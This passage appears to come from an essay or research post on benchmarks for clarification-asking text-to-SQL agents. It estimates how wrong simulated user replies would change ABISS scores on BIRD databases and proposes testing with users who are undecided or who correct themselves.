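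The large gains in ABISS would probably remain after this correction. If a third of the replies had been wrong, spread evenly over the questions, and every correct answer had depended on a reply, the average score on the BIRD databases would have fallen from 64.6% to about 43%. That is still twice the 20.3% that models scored when they couldn't ask.

The objection is stronger for users who haven't decided what they mean. If the manager has never considered whether refunds should count, there is no intention for the agent to discover, and a single gold query is again arbitrary. A useful agent would explain that Acme leads before refunds and Birch leads after them, and let the manager decide. Current tests can't score this properly because their users have already decided what they mean.

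Testers could at least include some users who say "I don't know" and others who give a wrong reply but correct it when they see the result. For the first group, the evaluator could accept any reading the agent states clearly and implements correctly. For the second, it could check whether the agent's answer shows its assumption clearly enough for the user to notice the mistake.
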